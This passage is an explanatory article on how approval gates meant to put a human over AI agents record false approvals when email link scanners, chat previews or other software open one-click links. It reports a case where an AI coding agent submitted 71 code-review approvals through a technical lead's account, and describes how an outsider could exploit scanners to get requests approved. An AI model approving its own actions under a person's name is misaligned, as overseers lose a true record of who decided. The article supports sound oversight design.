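# When software answers for the human: false approvals in the oversight of AI agents

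## What an approval record is supposed to prove

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. It can search a database, send email, change files or make a payment. Many organisations let agents do most of this unattended but require a person's approval before an action with serious or permanent effects. When the person approves, the system stores an approval record with the decision, the approver's name and the time. Managers and auditors later treat that record as evidence that someone considered the action and agreed to it.

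An approval record can be wrong even when nobody has lied or attacked the system. Approval requests often arrive by email or chat, where a lot of ordinary software opens, previews and answers messages before the recipient does, or instead of them. Some of that software can trigger an approval, and the resulting record may be identical to one a person would have left.

### Why agents wait

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company, names payments, deletions and external communications as operations that need oversight. Mistakes in all of these are hard to undo. Gupta gives an example in *Email as the Human-in-the-Loop for AI Agents*. An agent reading support tickets concludes that 12 users have hit the same login bug and drafts an email to them with a workaround. The advice or the list of users might be wrong, and the email can't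 be recalled once it is sent. So the agent pauses, and a developer gets a message with the bug, a few of the addresses and the exact text to be sent. Some rules also require a human decision, however good the agent is.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals. Its guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, instead sorts actions by risk. Agents may read data freely, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and outside messages need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or a separate channel. Fixed rules should set the risk level, because text inside a request could cause a language model to mark the request as harmless. A reviewer may also give standing approval for routine operations, as long as it covers only a specific command or resource and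 the reviewer can revoke it.

One consequence of sorting by risk is that the requests which do reach a person are the ones where a false approval costs most.

### How one approval travels

Suppose a company's purchasing agent has matched an invoice to a delivery and proposes to pay the supplier $40,000. Company policy requires the finance manager's approval for a payment of that size. The request goes through six steps:

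1. The agent calls the payment software with the supplier's name, the bank account and the amount.
2. The approval gate, which is the point where the system holds an action until it has a recorded approval, stores the request and pauses the task. It also creates a token, a long string of characters that identifies this one paused task.
3. The system emails the finance manager a short description of the payment with two approval links, Approve and Reject. Each link is a web address with the token inside it.
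4. A response comes back. Opening one of the links sends a request to the company's endpoint, a web address where a program waits for such requests.
5. That program checks the token and writes the approval record.
6. The gate releases the payment, and the agent carries on with its work.

Later the log reads "approved", with the finance manager's name and a time beside it.

The wait between the third and fourth steps can be short or very long. Cloudflare's gate can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running. Gupta's agent checks for a decision every three seconds, and the links in its emails expire after 24 hours.

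The arrangement in the example is ordinary. Serverless Land's *Human in the Loop (AWS CDK)*, a ready-made design for developers to copy, advertises "one-click email approve/reject links". AWS's tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* supplies complete code for the same arrangement, including an email with separate Approve and Reject links.

### GET, POST and links that work for anyone

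Step four depends on a detail of HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to communicate. Each HTTP request starts with a method, a word that identifies the kind of request. The two common methods are GET, for fetching information, and POST, for submitting it. Clicking on a link makes a GET request and submitting a form makes a POST request, according to thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*. The HTTP specification classes GET as a safe method, meaning that the sender is asking to read something and does not expect to change anything.

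A link in an email can only produce a GET request, according to *Good Practices for Capability URLs* from W3C, the web's main standards body. GET requests are meant for retrieving information, but an Approve link that records the decision as soon as it opens uses one to release $40,000.

The finance manager in the example never logs in, because the token in the link's address takes the place of a password. This kind of address is called a bearer link, or a "capability URL" in W3C's terminology, and it works for anyone who has it, with no check of who they are. A password-reset link is a familiar example. Bearer links spare people from creating an account for something they do twice a year. They are also easy to pass on, which W3C counts among the reasons for using them. For example, a meeting organiser can send one link to a contact at another company, who can forward it to whichever colleagues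 should attend.

A link that works for anyone who has it is convenient for a meeting poll but a problem for a payment. Copies of a web address end up in browser histories, server logs and email backups, and each copy works as well as the original. To limit the damage, Gupta's server signs each link with a secret key, so that it can detect a forged or altered one, and accepts each link only once. Gupta concludes that "Clicking the button is the proof they have the right to decide." But the signature proves only that the server issued this link for this action and this answer, not who or what opened it. Gupta concedes that the scheme is only as secure as the approver's inbox, but the concern there is an intruder. Even without an intruder, several programs that the approver's own company installed may have access to the inbox.

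In AWS's tutorial code, the approval record can name someone who never opened the approval link. The endpoint accepts a plain GET request and requires no login. When a request arrives from the Approve link, the program writes "Task approved by" followed by an email address that the developer entered during setup, regardless of who opened the link. If the finance manager forwarded the message and an assistant opened the link, the entry would still name the finance manager. This is teaching code, and a careful company would build more around it. AWS's security guidance calls for a separate approval application that presents the decision to the reviewer and logs the reviewer's identity, but it links to this tutorial as a worked example.

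### Five questions behind one word

So the log reads "approved". Whether that entry is good evidence depends on the answers to five separate questions:

1. Did a response arrive?
2. Did a person make it?
3. Which person?
4. What did the system show that person?
5. Did that person mean to choose?

"Approved" in a record is only a value that a program wrote, and a program can write it in error. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating sequences of steps. They ran each workflow twice from the same starting point, once with an Approve and once with a Reject. The two runs could be compared fairly in 59 workflows, and four of those carried out the action after the Reject. Three never checked the answer. The fourth correctly followed its branch for rejected requests, but that branch set the status to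 "Approved"; changing the word to "Pending" fixed the problem. The researchers chose published workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate of the failure rate inside companies. The result does show that a log can contain an approval when the only response was a refusal.

The London startup Bashi AI required every change to its main body of code to be approved by someone other than the change's author. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) reviewed 263 changes that had met this rule and found that 71 rested only on approvals that an AI coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub, which hosts the code, recorded all of these as ordinary approvals by the lead. Manji, who was the technical lead, does not conclude that all 71 changes lacked a human decision. The lead had made some of the decisions and left others to the agent,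 but nobody recorded which were which.

A name in the record helps answer the third question, but it is only as reliable as the check that produced it. Cloudflare's guide includes a sample table for storing approvals, with columns for the workflow, the decision, who decided, when, and the reason. The column for who decided holds whatever text the calling program supplies, and in the guide's sample screen the Approve button always supplies "admin", whoever presses it. A real deployment would presumably record the logged-in user's identity, but the column would look equally complete either way. Even a correctly identified person may not have the authority to approve $40,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents together, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right. It lists the approver's identity and authority as separate items that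 the record should contain, along with the information the approver had in front of them.

That information is the subject of the fourth question, and many records leave it out. Cloudflare's sample table has no column for it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry stating "Alice approved" does not identify which version Alice approved, or under which policy. Suppose the finance manager agreed to pay $40,000 into the supplier's usual account, and the account number in the stored request changed an hour later. The entry would look the same, but it would now appear to authorize a payment the manager never saw.

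Finally, an approval record is supposed to prove that the person intended to approve, which can be false even when the earlier conditions are met. The finance manager, reading email on a phone, taps Approve expecting to see a page with the invoice, but the tap itself approves the payment. The right person responded, and the email described the payment correctly, but the manager was still gathering information when the money went out.

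A "no" to an early question usually settles the later ones, because if no person responded, nobody saw the request or made a choice. A "yes" settles much less. For example, proof that the link opened at 14:02 answers the first question but is almost no help with the other four.

### Stand-ins

A stand-in is software whose activity the system records as a human reviewer's decision although no human made it. Several kinds of program can end up in this position:

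- link scanners, security software that opens the links in a message to check whether they are dangerous;
- unfurlers, the parts of chat and mail programs that fetch a link to show a preview of the page;
- auto-responders, which reply to incoming messages without a person, as an out-of-office notice does;
- relay bots, which carry requests and answers between an approver and the approval gate under their own account;
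- other AI agents that can use the approver's mailbox or accounts.

None of these is inherently a stand-in. A relay bot is a messenger if it delivers the finance manager's "yes" and a stand-in if it produces the "yes" itself. This makes the approvals at Bashi AI hard to sort, because some of the 71 may belong in one group and some in the other.

A stand-in is silent when it leaves the same record a human decision would. In AWS's tutorial, the wording is identical because one line of code produces the sentence in both cases. No error appears, because the gate received a valid token and resumed the task as it should. People then discover the false approval only by luck. Users of one purchasing system went to approve orders and found them already approved, which Bolba, in *Order approval email states the order has already been approved*, attributes to email scanning software. If the approver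 forgets the message, or would have approved the payment anyway, nobody has a reason to check.

People who approve without reading are a different problem, because a human did respond, but it is also a large one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. It also reports that when the company had a dangerous command inserted into one prompt for each of 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the policy states.

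An automatic approver isn't a stand-in either if its operators disclose that it is automatic. In the feature Anthropic was announcing, for example, a classifier allows or blocks commands, and users know that a classifier is doing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues put this disclosure in the record itself, where each entry shows whether the approval came from a person, a reused earlier decision or an automatic rule. With such a field, an auditor looking into the $40,000 payment could at least tell which kind of approval the system had recorded.

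## Email security scanners that open approval links

Link scanners protect people from phishing, which is email that tricks the recipient into visiting a harmful site or giving away a password. Some checks only compare a web address with a list of known bad ones, which doesn't affect an approval. Others open the address to see what it leads to. If the address is the finance manager's Approve link, the approval gate receives a GET request with a valid token, much as it would if the manager had clicked.

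### What happens to a link in corporate mail

Microsoft's scanner, Safe Links, is part of Defender for Office 365, a security product for businesses. A built-in policy applies Safe Links to every mailbox at any company with at least one Defender licence, so it may be running even if nobody there chose it. Microsoft's administrator documentation describes how it handles a link at each stage.

Safe Links normally starts by replacing each address in the message with a longer one on Microsoft's servers, so that a later click passes through Microsoft before it reaches the site. The recipient can still see the original address by hovering over the link. This rewriting alone sends nothing to the approval gate.

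Safe Links also scans links before the message is delivered, even for customers who have turned rewriting off. Under Microsoft's recommended settings, it scans suspicious links and links to files in real time and holds the message until the scan finishes. These settings also cover messages between colleagues, so an approval email isn't exempt from scanning just because it is internal.

When the recipient clicks, Safe Links checks the address again, this time against a list of known malicious sites. It checks again because attackers now send harmless links and redirect them to malicious sites after delivery, according to Microsoft's help pages. If an address has no valid reputation, Safe Links also "detonates" it in the background, which means opening it in a sealed-off environment to see what it does.

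Each approval link has its own token, so nobody has visited that exact address before. Safe Links could easily treat it as an address without a reputation, unless it goes by the reputation of the whole site. Microsoft doesn't say that Safe Links opens every link it scans.

Some products also open links in an isolated browser. Cloudflare's *Link actions* describes one such feature, Email Link Isolation. When a person clicks a suspicious link, a remote server loads the page and displays it in the person's browser tab, so any malware stays on the server. Any approval that results is the person's own, but the request reaches the approval gate from the security company's server instead of the approver's computer. An auditor who looked only at network addresses could therefore mistake a real click for a scan.

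### How other products differ

Defend, a product from the security company KnowBe4, scans a link when the email arrives and again at every click. KnowBe4's *Defend Link Scanning Overview* states that "Our link scanning breaks one-time use links", and gives account activation emails as an example. If link rewriting is on, Defend follows the link to find any redirects; otherwise, it checks the address without opening the link.

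Mimecast, which sells a mail gateway (a server that filters a company's email before delivery), scans further into the site. Its most thorough scan loads the page behind a link, along with content from any redirects and from other sites the page links to, according to Mimecast's *Targeted Threat Protection*. It also follows every link on the page. The scanner can therefore reach an Approve link on a web page that the email links to, even if the email itself doesn't contain the Approve link. Mimecast doesn't keep scan results for reuse, so each click starts a new scan.

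Mimecast's pages differ on which links it scans before delivery. Its page on scanning describes a scan on arrival and mentions no exceptions, but its configuration guide says that Mimecast scans only links it classes as higher risk before delivery. If the configuration guide is right, the scanner could leave the links in one approval email unopened before delivery and open those in the next.

The evidence on Proofpoint, another email security company, is also mixed. Proofpoint advertises a feature that holds suspicious messages while it runs their links in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. But the University of Illinois' *Email, Spam Control, URL defense re-writing frequently asked questions* says that Proofpoint doesn't visit a site until the recipient clicks, so one-time links still work. The University of Wisconsin's *Email Security* page says that testing suggests one-time links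 usually work, and it explains how to report any that break. The universities may not have had the feature that holds messages.

For people who read Gmail in other mail programs, Google's *Protect users from suspicious links in IMAP email clients* describes only a check made when they click a link.

Whether a scanner opens an approval link depends on the product, its settings and how risky the link appears. A developer who tests an approval email on their own mailbox therefore learns little about whether a scanner will open the link in the finance manager's mailbox.

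### The $40,000 payment, second by second

Suppose the finance manager's company uses a scanner that opens links before delivery, and the approval gate records a decision as soon as a link opens. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | The purchasing system emails the approval request to the finance manager. |
| 14:02:03 | The company's mail gateway receives the message and holds it for scanning. |
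| 14:02:05 | The scanner opens the Approve link. The endpoint finds a valid token and writes "approved" beside the finance manager's name. |
| 14:02:06 | The gate releases the $40,000. |
| 14:02:07 | The scanner opens the Reject link. The endpoint replies that the request already has an answer. |
| 14:02:20 | The scan finds nothing harmful, and the gateway delivers the message. |
| 14:47:00 | The finance manager reads the message, doesn't recognise the bank account and clicks Reject. A page appears saying that the request has already been answered. |

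The payment went out 14 seconds before the request reached the manager's inbox. The approval record doesn't show this, because it contains the time of the decision but not the time of delivery. Someone would have to compare it with the mail gateway's log to see that the manager couldn't have approved the payment.

The protections in Gupta's design, described earlier, wouldn't have helped. The server's signature on the link was genuine, the link was well within its 24-hour limit, and the scanner was the first to open it, so making the link single-use wouldn't have blocked the visit.

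### Why the answer may be Approve or Reject

A scanner opens links without choosing between approval and rejection, so the recorded answer depends on the order in which it opens them and on how the gate handles a second answer. If the gate keeps the first answer, it records the one from the link opened first. If a later answer can replace an earlier one, the log may show Reject for a payment that the gate released one second earlier. If the scanner opens only one of the links, perhaps because it samples them or rates one as riskier, the gate records the answer from that link.

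A scanner may not open links in the order they appear in the email. If it opens both at about the same time, the recorded answer could be Approve for one email and Reject for the next, depending on which request arrives first. Putting the Reject link at the top is therefore weak protection.

A false Reject is usually less harmful than a false Approve because no money is sent. It still delays the supplier's payment, and the log attributes the refusal to the finance manager.

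### The Power Automate cases

The clearest reports of approval requests being answered without human input come from users of Power Automate (formerly Microsoft Flow), Microsoft's tool for automating sequences of steps. One of its actions, "Send email with options", emails someone a set of choices and should pause the sequence, or "flow", until that person picks one.

On Microsoft's user forum, jparis described a flow that always finished instantly with the second of its two options, "Not needed". jparis posted a screenshot whose file name is dated 8 August 2019. Building a new flow made no difference. Then the flow began finishing with the other option, "Completed", even when Outlook was closed. According to jparis, Microsoft's support staff reproduced the fault and reported a fix, but the problem continued and they passed the case to the Office 365 team.

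A second thread involved a real approval step. ACalderonCW reported in *Send email with options automatically selects an option* that colleagues had received the emails and clicked nothing, yet the flow recorded "Reject" and continued. An earlier version of the flow had recorded "Approve".

Users worked out a cause themselves. A later contributor to jparis's thread explained that the options in the email are ordinary links to Microsoft's servers, and that opening one registers an answer. The contributor's company used Mimecast, which opened the links to check them and so answered the request. The contributor suspected, but did not know, that jparis had the same problem. In ACalderonCW's thread, a user called Moths also blamed Mimecast.

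The same setting helped in both threads. When "Show HTML confirmation dialog" is set to Yes, the link opens a page with a button, and the flow waits until someone presses it. Several users replied that this solved the problem. Their replies are also the best evidence for the diagnosis, because a button would stop a program that only opens links but probably wouldn't fix a fault inside the flow.

Some details fit the scanner explanation less well. Moths wrote that the filter always returned the first option, while jparis at first always got the second. The two companies' scanners may have opened the links in different orders. Another user's report in jparis's thread is harder to explain. That user's flow continued by itself when the email offered "Proceed" and "Cancel", but waited properly when "Proceed" was the only option. A scanner that opens every link should have opened that one too.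 Nobody in the thread explained this or posted a server log showing the scanner's visits.

The evidence that scanners have given false answers comes from forum reports. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger, because Mimecast documents that its scanner loads the pages behind links.

More recent evidence is weaker. Meneguzzi (2026), in *PowerAutomate Email Response Already REceived*, wrote that a flow had collected approvals from someone at another company for several months. Then new requests began showing that person a notice that the response had already been received. An AI-generated answer on the page lists a link scanner and a repeated click by the approver among the possible causes, but nobody confirmed either. The answer also suggests using the email only as a notification and approving inside Power Automate, which would avoid the problem if a scanner is to blame.

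### The same fault in email address verification

Many websites check a new user's email address by sending a link to it. Opening the link counts as proof that the user controls the mailbox. Like the $40,000 approval, this check treats a visit to a web address as a person's confirmation, and it fails in the same way.

*Microsoft SafeLinks Triggers Email Validation*, a web developer's post on the forum of the website-building system Concrete CMS, describes a typical case. The client's staff were testing registration on a new site. They all received the validation and welcome emails at roughly the same time, although none of them had clicked anything. When they did click the validation link, the site reported an error validating the token. Their IT department told the developer that it used Safe Links, which tests each link in an email. This is also a forum report, but the early welcome emails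 show that the site had accepted the visits as confirmation, not merely that the links had stopped working.

Companies use Amazon's Simple Email Service (SES) to send email in bulk. Before a customer can send from an address, SES emails that address a verification link. Opening the link gives the customer's account permission to send from the address. In *AWS SES Verification Phishing* (ramimac.me, 2023), a security researcher reported that any GET request to the link completes the verification, so an automated system that retrieves the link can complete it too. The researcher recommended that the link open a page asking the user to confirm.

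Amazon's documentation gives no sign that this has changed. As of July 2026, AWS's *Creating and verifying identities in Amazon SES* still instructs users to open the email and "click the link to complete the verification process", and mentions no further step. The link lasts 24 hours. AWS's *How to verify an email address in SES* likewise tells readers to "simply open the link in your browser", although its detailed steps describe pasting the link into a browser and confirming it. The mention of confirming could refer to a button or just be loose wording.

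These instructions are written for people using browsers, so they don't show whether Amazon's servers now block visits from scanners. Amazon could have added such a filter without changing the instructions. The 2023 finding is probably still correct, but confirming it would take a new test in which a program rather than a person opens a fresh link.

### A false decision and a used-up link

In the $40,000 example, the scanner's visit caused two harms, either of which can occur without the other. It recorded a decision that nobody had made, and it used up the link, so the finance manager could no longer answer.

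Email scanners can lock people out of websites that replace passwords with single-use sign-in links. In *"Link protect" software breaks passwordless auth*, a thread on the forum of the sign-in software company Auth0, users complained that scanners were using up these links first. One saw many visits from Microsoft's network addresses, and some of that site's users had their accounts blocked after requesting several new links. Another reported that people who couldn't sign in through their corporate Outlook accounts had no trouble with personal Gmail accounts. In a separate thread, *Safelink process with Microsoft outlook*, Maksym reported that an emailed link for unblocking an account was used up before anyone opened it.

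Companies as well as forum users have documented this lockout. KnowBe4 warns about it with one-time links, and Broadcom tells customers who get a "Link already used" error from its status portal that a Safe Links policy inspected the link and caused it to expire.

A lockout can also happen when the person acts before the scanner does. The Plugin People, a company that makes an email add-on for the project-tracking program Jira, documents this case in *Security Scanners consuming one time links*. After the approver clicks, the scanner opens the link before the approver's browser does, so the browser displays a warning that the token has already been used. The approval has gone through and matches the link the person chose, so the record is right even though the warning suggests a failure.

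People tend to notice when a used-up link locks them out, but a false approval can go unnoticed. This probably explains why complaints about used-up links are so common and reports of false approvals are comparatively rare. But if a link is already used up when its recipient first clicks it, the server must have accepted some other visit as the one permitted use. If the link had approved a payment, that visit would have released the money.

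The two harms also differ in which remedies work. One user in the Auth0 thread suggested letting a link work repeatedly for about ten minutes instead of once. That would let people sign in after a scanner had opened the link, but a scanner that opened an approval link would still register a decision. Another suggestion in the thread, to send a code instead of a link, would address both harms because the scanner would have no link to open.

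### Exempting the links from scanning

The usual advice is to exempt certain links from scanning. KnowBe4 recommends an exception for any site that sends one-time links, Broadcom gives similar advice, and an exception in Safe Links solved Maksym's problem. Safe Links does not scan sites on its "Do not rewrite" list before delivery, but it may still block them when the user clicks. Microsoft directs administrators who want no scanning at either stage to a separate allow list.

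An exception covers only the mailboxes it was set up for. The company that sends the approval request can add one for its own mailboxes but not for an outside approver's mailbox, such as Meneguzzi's, and every other company that receives such requests would need its own exception. Exempting a site also weakens protection, because if an attacker later took over the site, the scanner would let its links through unchecked.

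The problem can also return when a company changes its mail filter or the filter's maker changes how it scans. In *O365 URL Scan/Safe Links impact to one-time URL*, posted on another Microsoft forum, Yu (2019) asked whether Microsoft's scanning would affect one-time links. In March 2023 another user replied that the scanner followed links before the recipient did and broke them. An approval gate that relies on exceptions depends on settings its builders can't see and other people may change without telling them.

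### When an outsider causes the email

The same fault that causes accidental approvals can also help an attacker. Anyone can type in another person's address, so a service emails a link that only someone with access to that mailbox should be able to open. But a scanner with access to the mailbox opens the link no matter who caused the message to be sent. An outsider can therefore enter a victim's address and have the victim's own security software confirm the request, without breaking into the mailbox or even seeing the link.

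Trusona, a company that sells sign-in software, warned other security firms that scanner visits could let someone register with another person's email address. It responded by adding a second click to its own registration process. The Jankesec Cybersecurity Blog reaches the same conclusion about product demonstrations that start as soon as an emailed link opens, and adds that a company could end up paying for trial systems that none of its employees requested. Neither source describes an actual incident.

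The risk carries over to AI agents because outsiders can often trigger an approval request through ordinary actions. The purchasing agent in the example asks for approval whenever it has matched an invoice to a delivery, so a supplier who sends an inflated invoice also triggers an email to the finance manager. The manager is supposed to catch the wrong amount, but if a scanner opens the approval link first, the invoice gets paid and the log shows that the manager approved it.

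The Jankesec Cybersecurity Blog blames this problem on the application that treats a visit to a web address as proof of a person's intention. The HTTP specification supports that view, because a scanner that sends a GET request is using the web as intended. The people who build the approval gate are also the only ones who can fix the fault for every approver at once. Forum users tend to blame the scanner instead, and one called Mimecast's software "awful".

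## Chat link previews that open approval links

Chat programs also open links before anyone clicks on them, but they do it to show people where a link leads. When someone posts a news article in Slack, the program's unfurler fetches the article to make a card with the headline and a picture, which appears under the message. The unfurler fetches an Approve link the same way, and a gate that treats any visit as a decision then releases the payment.

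### How an unfurler works

The unfurler finds a web address in a message and sends a GET request to it, as a browser would. It then builds a card from the page's title, short description and picture, which many websites supply for this purpose. If the address is an approval link, the GET request triggers a false approval before the unfurler has anything to display. If the gate returns a page titled "Request approved", the card may show that title to everyone in the channel.

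Chat programs differ in which computer requests the linked page and when. Slack and Telegram fetch the page from their own servers after someone posts the message. Teams usually prepares the preview while the sender is still writing. WhatsApp and iMessage generally build the preview on the sender's device and send it with the message, so the recipient's phone doesn't need to visit the site.

A program usually sends approval requests automatically. In Slack or Telegram, posting the message can be enough to trigger a preview. In the other three, a preview normally starts when a person enters a link, so an automated request is less likely to trigger one unless the sending software requests it.

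People also paste links into chats. Suppose the finance manager gets the $40,000 request by email, doesn't recognise the supplier, and pastes the Approve link into WhatsApp to ask a colleague. The manager's phone may open the link while they are still typing the question. That web request would come from the manager's own device and network, so an auditor checking network addresses would have no reason to doubt it.

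Chat apps generate previews quickly because people expect to see the card along with the message. Slack's servers may open an approval link within a second of the message appearing, before the manager has read it. If the gate keeps the first answer it receives, that answer will nearly always come from the unfurler rather than the manager.

A developer can easily miss this in testing. One common test is to copy the approval link from a log and open it in a browser. Another is to run the workflow with saved output from the chat step, so that it doesn't post a new message each time. Both tests can pass because the link is never posted in a chat, so no unfurler opens it.

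### A preview that resumed a workflow

The clearest case comes from a user of n8n, the automation tool whose public workflows Deng and colleagues tested. In *Don't understand Wait or Respond to Webhook documentation*, the user, who was running an early version, 0.202.1, describes a workflow that was meant to post a link in Slack and wait until someone clicked it. Instead, the workflow posted the link and immediately sent its next message, an announcement that it had finished. Clicking the link only produced a notice that the workflow was already complete.

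The user rearranged the steps several times without success, then suspected Slack's previews. Sending the message through Teams solved the problem. The user then found an "Unfurl Links" option in n8n's Slack step, and leaving it off stopped Slack from opening the link. This is one person's account, with no server log, but the diagnosis is fairly secure because avoiding Slack's previews in two different ways fixed the problem.

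n8n's own forum advice at times relied on the same kind of link. When Pranay, in *Approval Workflow in n8n*, asked how to build an approval, the reply suggested emailing a link and continuing "once the page is visited".

Developers turn link previews off in the step that sends the chat message, not in the approval gate, so the setting protects only the messages sent with it. For example, Zapier's *Send new approval requests from Human in the Loop*, a template for sending approval requests through Telegram, has a "Disable Link Preview" field among the options for the Telegram message. If someone copies the link into a different chat, that chat's preview settings apply.

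### The Activepieces reports

Several users of Activepieces, a similar automation tool, have reported approval steps that seemed to approve themselves after the links were sent to Slack. On the company's forum, nadda described a workflow that passed its "Wait for Approval" step with the answer "true" before anyone had clicked either link. JoshML reported the same behaviour in *Approval Link piece does not wait for approval*, as did Bram in *Error in Todo, automatic aproval of Todo, when sending data to Slack*. All three workflows waited properly in test mode and failed only after they were published. Nobody in the threads explains what test mode did differently.

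One user in *Approval trigger issues or what is the time to wait* found that an approval request sent through Slack went through immediately, while one sent through Gmail waited as it should. That fits the preview explanation, since Slack would have fetched the link and nothing in that Gmail inbox seems to have done so. However, the person who started the thread had the same problem with a request apparently sent by email, so Slack previews can't account for every report.

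Activepieces staff confirmed the fault but didn't identify what opened the links. One staff member couldn't reproduce nadda's problem, but another later reproduced it and found that putting both the approval and the denial link in a Slack message triggered the endpoint without a click. This rules out a mistaken click by nadda. The second staff member promised a fix in the next release and suggested using a different approval step, made for Slack, until then.

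Staff gave JoshML a different explanation. JoshML's workflow had two approval steps, and staff said that a "Wait for Approval" step always passes if the first approval link is triggered. This could explain why the second approval didn't wait, but not how the first link was triggered when nobody had clicked it.

The best evidence against previews as the cause is in Bram's thread. Bram set Slack's "unfurl_links" option to false, and the approval still went through. But Bram put the option inside a block, one part of a Slack message's layout. It is meant to be set for the whole message, so the previews may have stayed on.

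In one report involving Teams, *Microsoft Teams "Request Approval from a User" auto-approves*, Adriell wrote that an approval step returned "true" without anyone touching the message. Staff replied that the step does wait for a person and asked for more details. The thread's title says the fault also occurred in test runs, but the post says it didn't.

Slack's unfurler is the most likely cause in the Slack cases because it opens links without a click and would affect Slack but not Gmail. Nobody in these threads established this, and a server log of what opened the links would probably have shown whether the unfurler was responsible.

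### n8n's bot filter

n8n now has a built-in operation for approvals, "Send and Wait for Response", which sends someone a message and pauses the workflow until an answer arrives. A forum user quotes the form of its links in *Human in the Loop*. Each consists of the address of the waiting workflow followed by "approved=true" or "approved=false". Links in a later thread, *Waiting webhook links use localhost in "Send and wait" emails*, have the same ending plus a signature. As in Gupta's design, the signature doesn't stop software from opening the link.

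These approvals now control AI agents as well as ordinary workflows. n8n's announcement *New human-in-the-loop capabilities add fine-grained control* recommends them for an agent's riskier steps. The requests go out through Slack, Teams or Gmail. In September 2026 n8n introduced agents that people can talk to in Slack or Telegram, and its *Changelog* tells builders to require approval for tools that write to their systems.

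On 11 March 2025, n8n's developers changed the code that handles visits to approval links. The change, *Do not trigger sendAndWait response on bot visit* (2025), is only a few lines long. With it in place, the program handles each visit as follows:

1. It looks up what kind of response the workflow is waiting for, which can be an approval, free text or a custom form.
2. If it is an approval, the program reads the visitor's user-agent string, a short text that browsers and other programs send to identify themselves. It passes this text to isbot, a ready-made piece of software that recognises the names of known bots.
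3. If isbot finds a match, the program sends back an empty page and the workflow keeps waiting.
4. Otherwise, the program reads the answer from the link. "approved=true" counts as an approval and any other value as a refusal.
5. The program returns a page saying that it has recorded the action, and the workflow resumes.

The second and third steps are new. They work only when a bot's user-agent string identifies it as a bot, because the visitor supplies that string and n8n can't verify it. Slack's unfurler normally includes its name in the string, so the filter should catch it. If a fetcher sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string, the program moves on to the fourth step and records a decision.

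Email scanners have good reason to look like browsers, because an attacker who recognized a scanner could show it a harmless page and save the malicious one for people. The filter is therefore better suited to chat previews than to email, although n8n sends approval requests through both.

The filter also doesn't change the underlying design, in which opening the link counts as answering. The same code already handled free-text responses differently, by displaying a form for the person to fill in when it receives a GET request. A similar form for approvals would have prevented any fetcher that only opens links from submitting one, regardless of the name it reported. The confirmation setting that helped Power Automate users works this way.

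The developers added one automated test with the change. It simulates a visit from Googlebot, Google's search crawler, to a link ending in "approved=false", and checks that n8n sends an empty reply. Googlebot is easy to detect because its user-agent string clearly identifies it. The test doesn't try the user-agent string of a chat unfurler, an email scanner or a normal browser.

isbot could also make the opposite mistake and match a real person's browser. That person would see a blank page, and the workflow would keep waiting. This would be confusing for the approver, but it wouldn't release a payment.

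The published change doesn't cite a bug report or identify the bot that prompted it. Given the early Slack case, a chat preview is plausible, but a crawler or an email scanner would fit the change's title equally well.

### Links and buttons in n8n today

n8n's *Approvals*, a page of its documentation, compares the link buttons that n8n still uses by default with a newer kind of approval that takes place inside Slack. For link buttons, it states that "anyone who has the link can respond, and n8n can't tell who clicked". The first decision stands, and later clicks lead to a page saying that no action is required. If an unfurler did get past the filter, the finance manager couldn't reverse its answer by clicking Decline.

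With link buttons, n8n's output records the decision and the time of the response but not who responded, so it can't name the wrong person, as AWS's tutorial code can. According to n8n's *Release notes*, version 2.30 added the time on 7 July 2026. A user had complained in *Include Slack Message Information in sendAndWait Response Output* that the response contained only true or false. An auditor can now compare the time of the response with the time of the Slack message. An approval one second after posting would be suspicious, although timing alone can't prove that software was responsible.

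The n8n documentation says link buttons open a "confirmation page". This page might ask the approver to confirm the decision, or it might confirm that n8n has already recorded it, as the page in the March 2025 code did. The documentation lists the page under "Where the decision happens", which suggests the first meaning, but it doesn't mention a button on the page. A developer can test this by opening an Approve link in a browser without pressing anything and seeing whether the workflow resumes.

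Some users would rather not have a page. In *How can i prevent Slack's modal from opening*, brm asked how to stop a window from appearing after a click, because the workflow needed only the word "approved".

The newer Slack approvals take one click and open no page. According to a reply in the forum thread *HUman in loop weired response*, a Slack button with a web address attached opens a browser tab, while a button without one makes Slack send n8n a message that includes the ID of the user who pressed it. With the second kind, the chat contains no approval link for an unfurler to open, so there is no need to distinguish people from bots by their user-agent strings.

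When a message arrives from Slack, n8n checks its signature to confirm that Slack sent it, then checks the user against a list of permitted approvers. Someone who isn't on the list gets a private notice, and the workflow keeps waiting. If the developer leaves the list empty, anyone who can see the message can answer, including every member of the channel if it was posted in one. The output includes the responder's ID, name and username, and usually an email address. This is much better evidence than a visit to a link, although it identifies a Slack account and not necessarily a person.

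The feature also fails safely when a developer hasn't finished setting it up. n8n checks the signatures with a signing secret, a key from the Slack app's settings. Without it, the buttons appear but pressing them does nothing. Under n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*, the Slack API credential must include the secret, but workflows that only send Slack messages don't need it until someone next edits the credential.

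The documentation still labels Slack approvals a preview feature and advises against relying on them in production. The release notes for version 2.35, dated 11 August 2026, say that the options for restricting and recording responders are available to everyone who uses n8n with Slack or Telegram. In Slack, the developer still has to turn on a setting called "Capture Who Responded". Otherwise n8n sends link buttons, and existing workflows continue to work as before. A company could therefore run the latest version of n8n while its older Slack approvals still depend on links.

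## Automatic replies and mail scripts that answer approval requests

In some approval systems, the approver replies to an email with a word such as "approved" instead of clicking a link, and a program reads the reply and records the decision. A scanner or unfurler has no link to open, but a mailbox can still send replies that its owner didn't write.

### How a gate reads a reply

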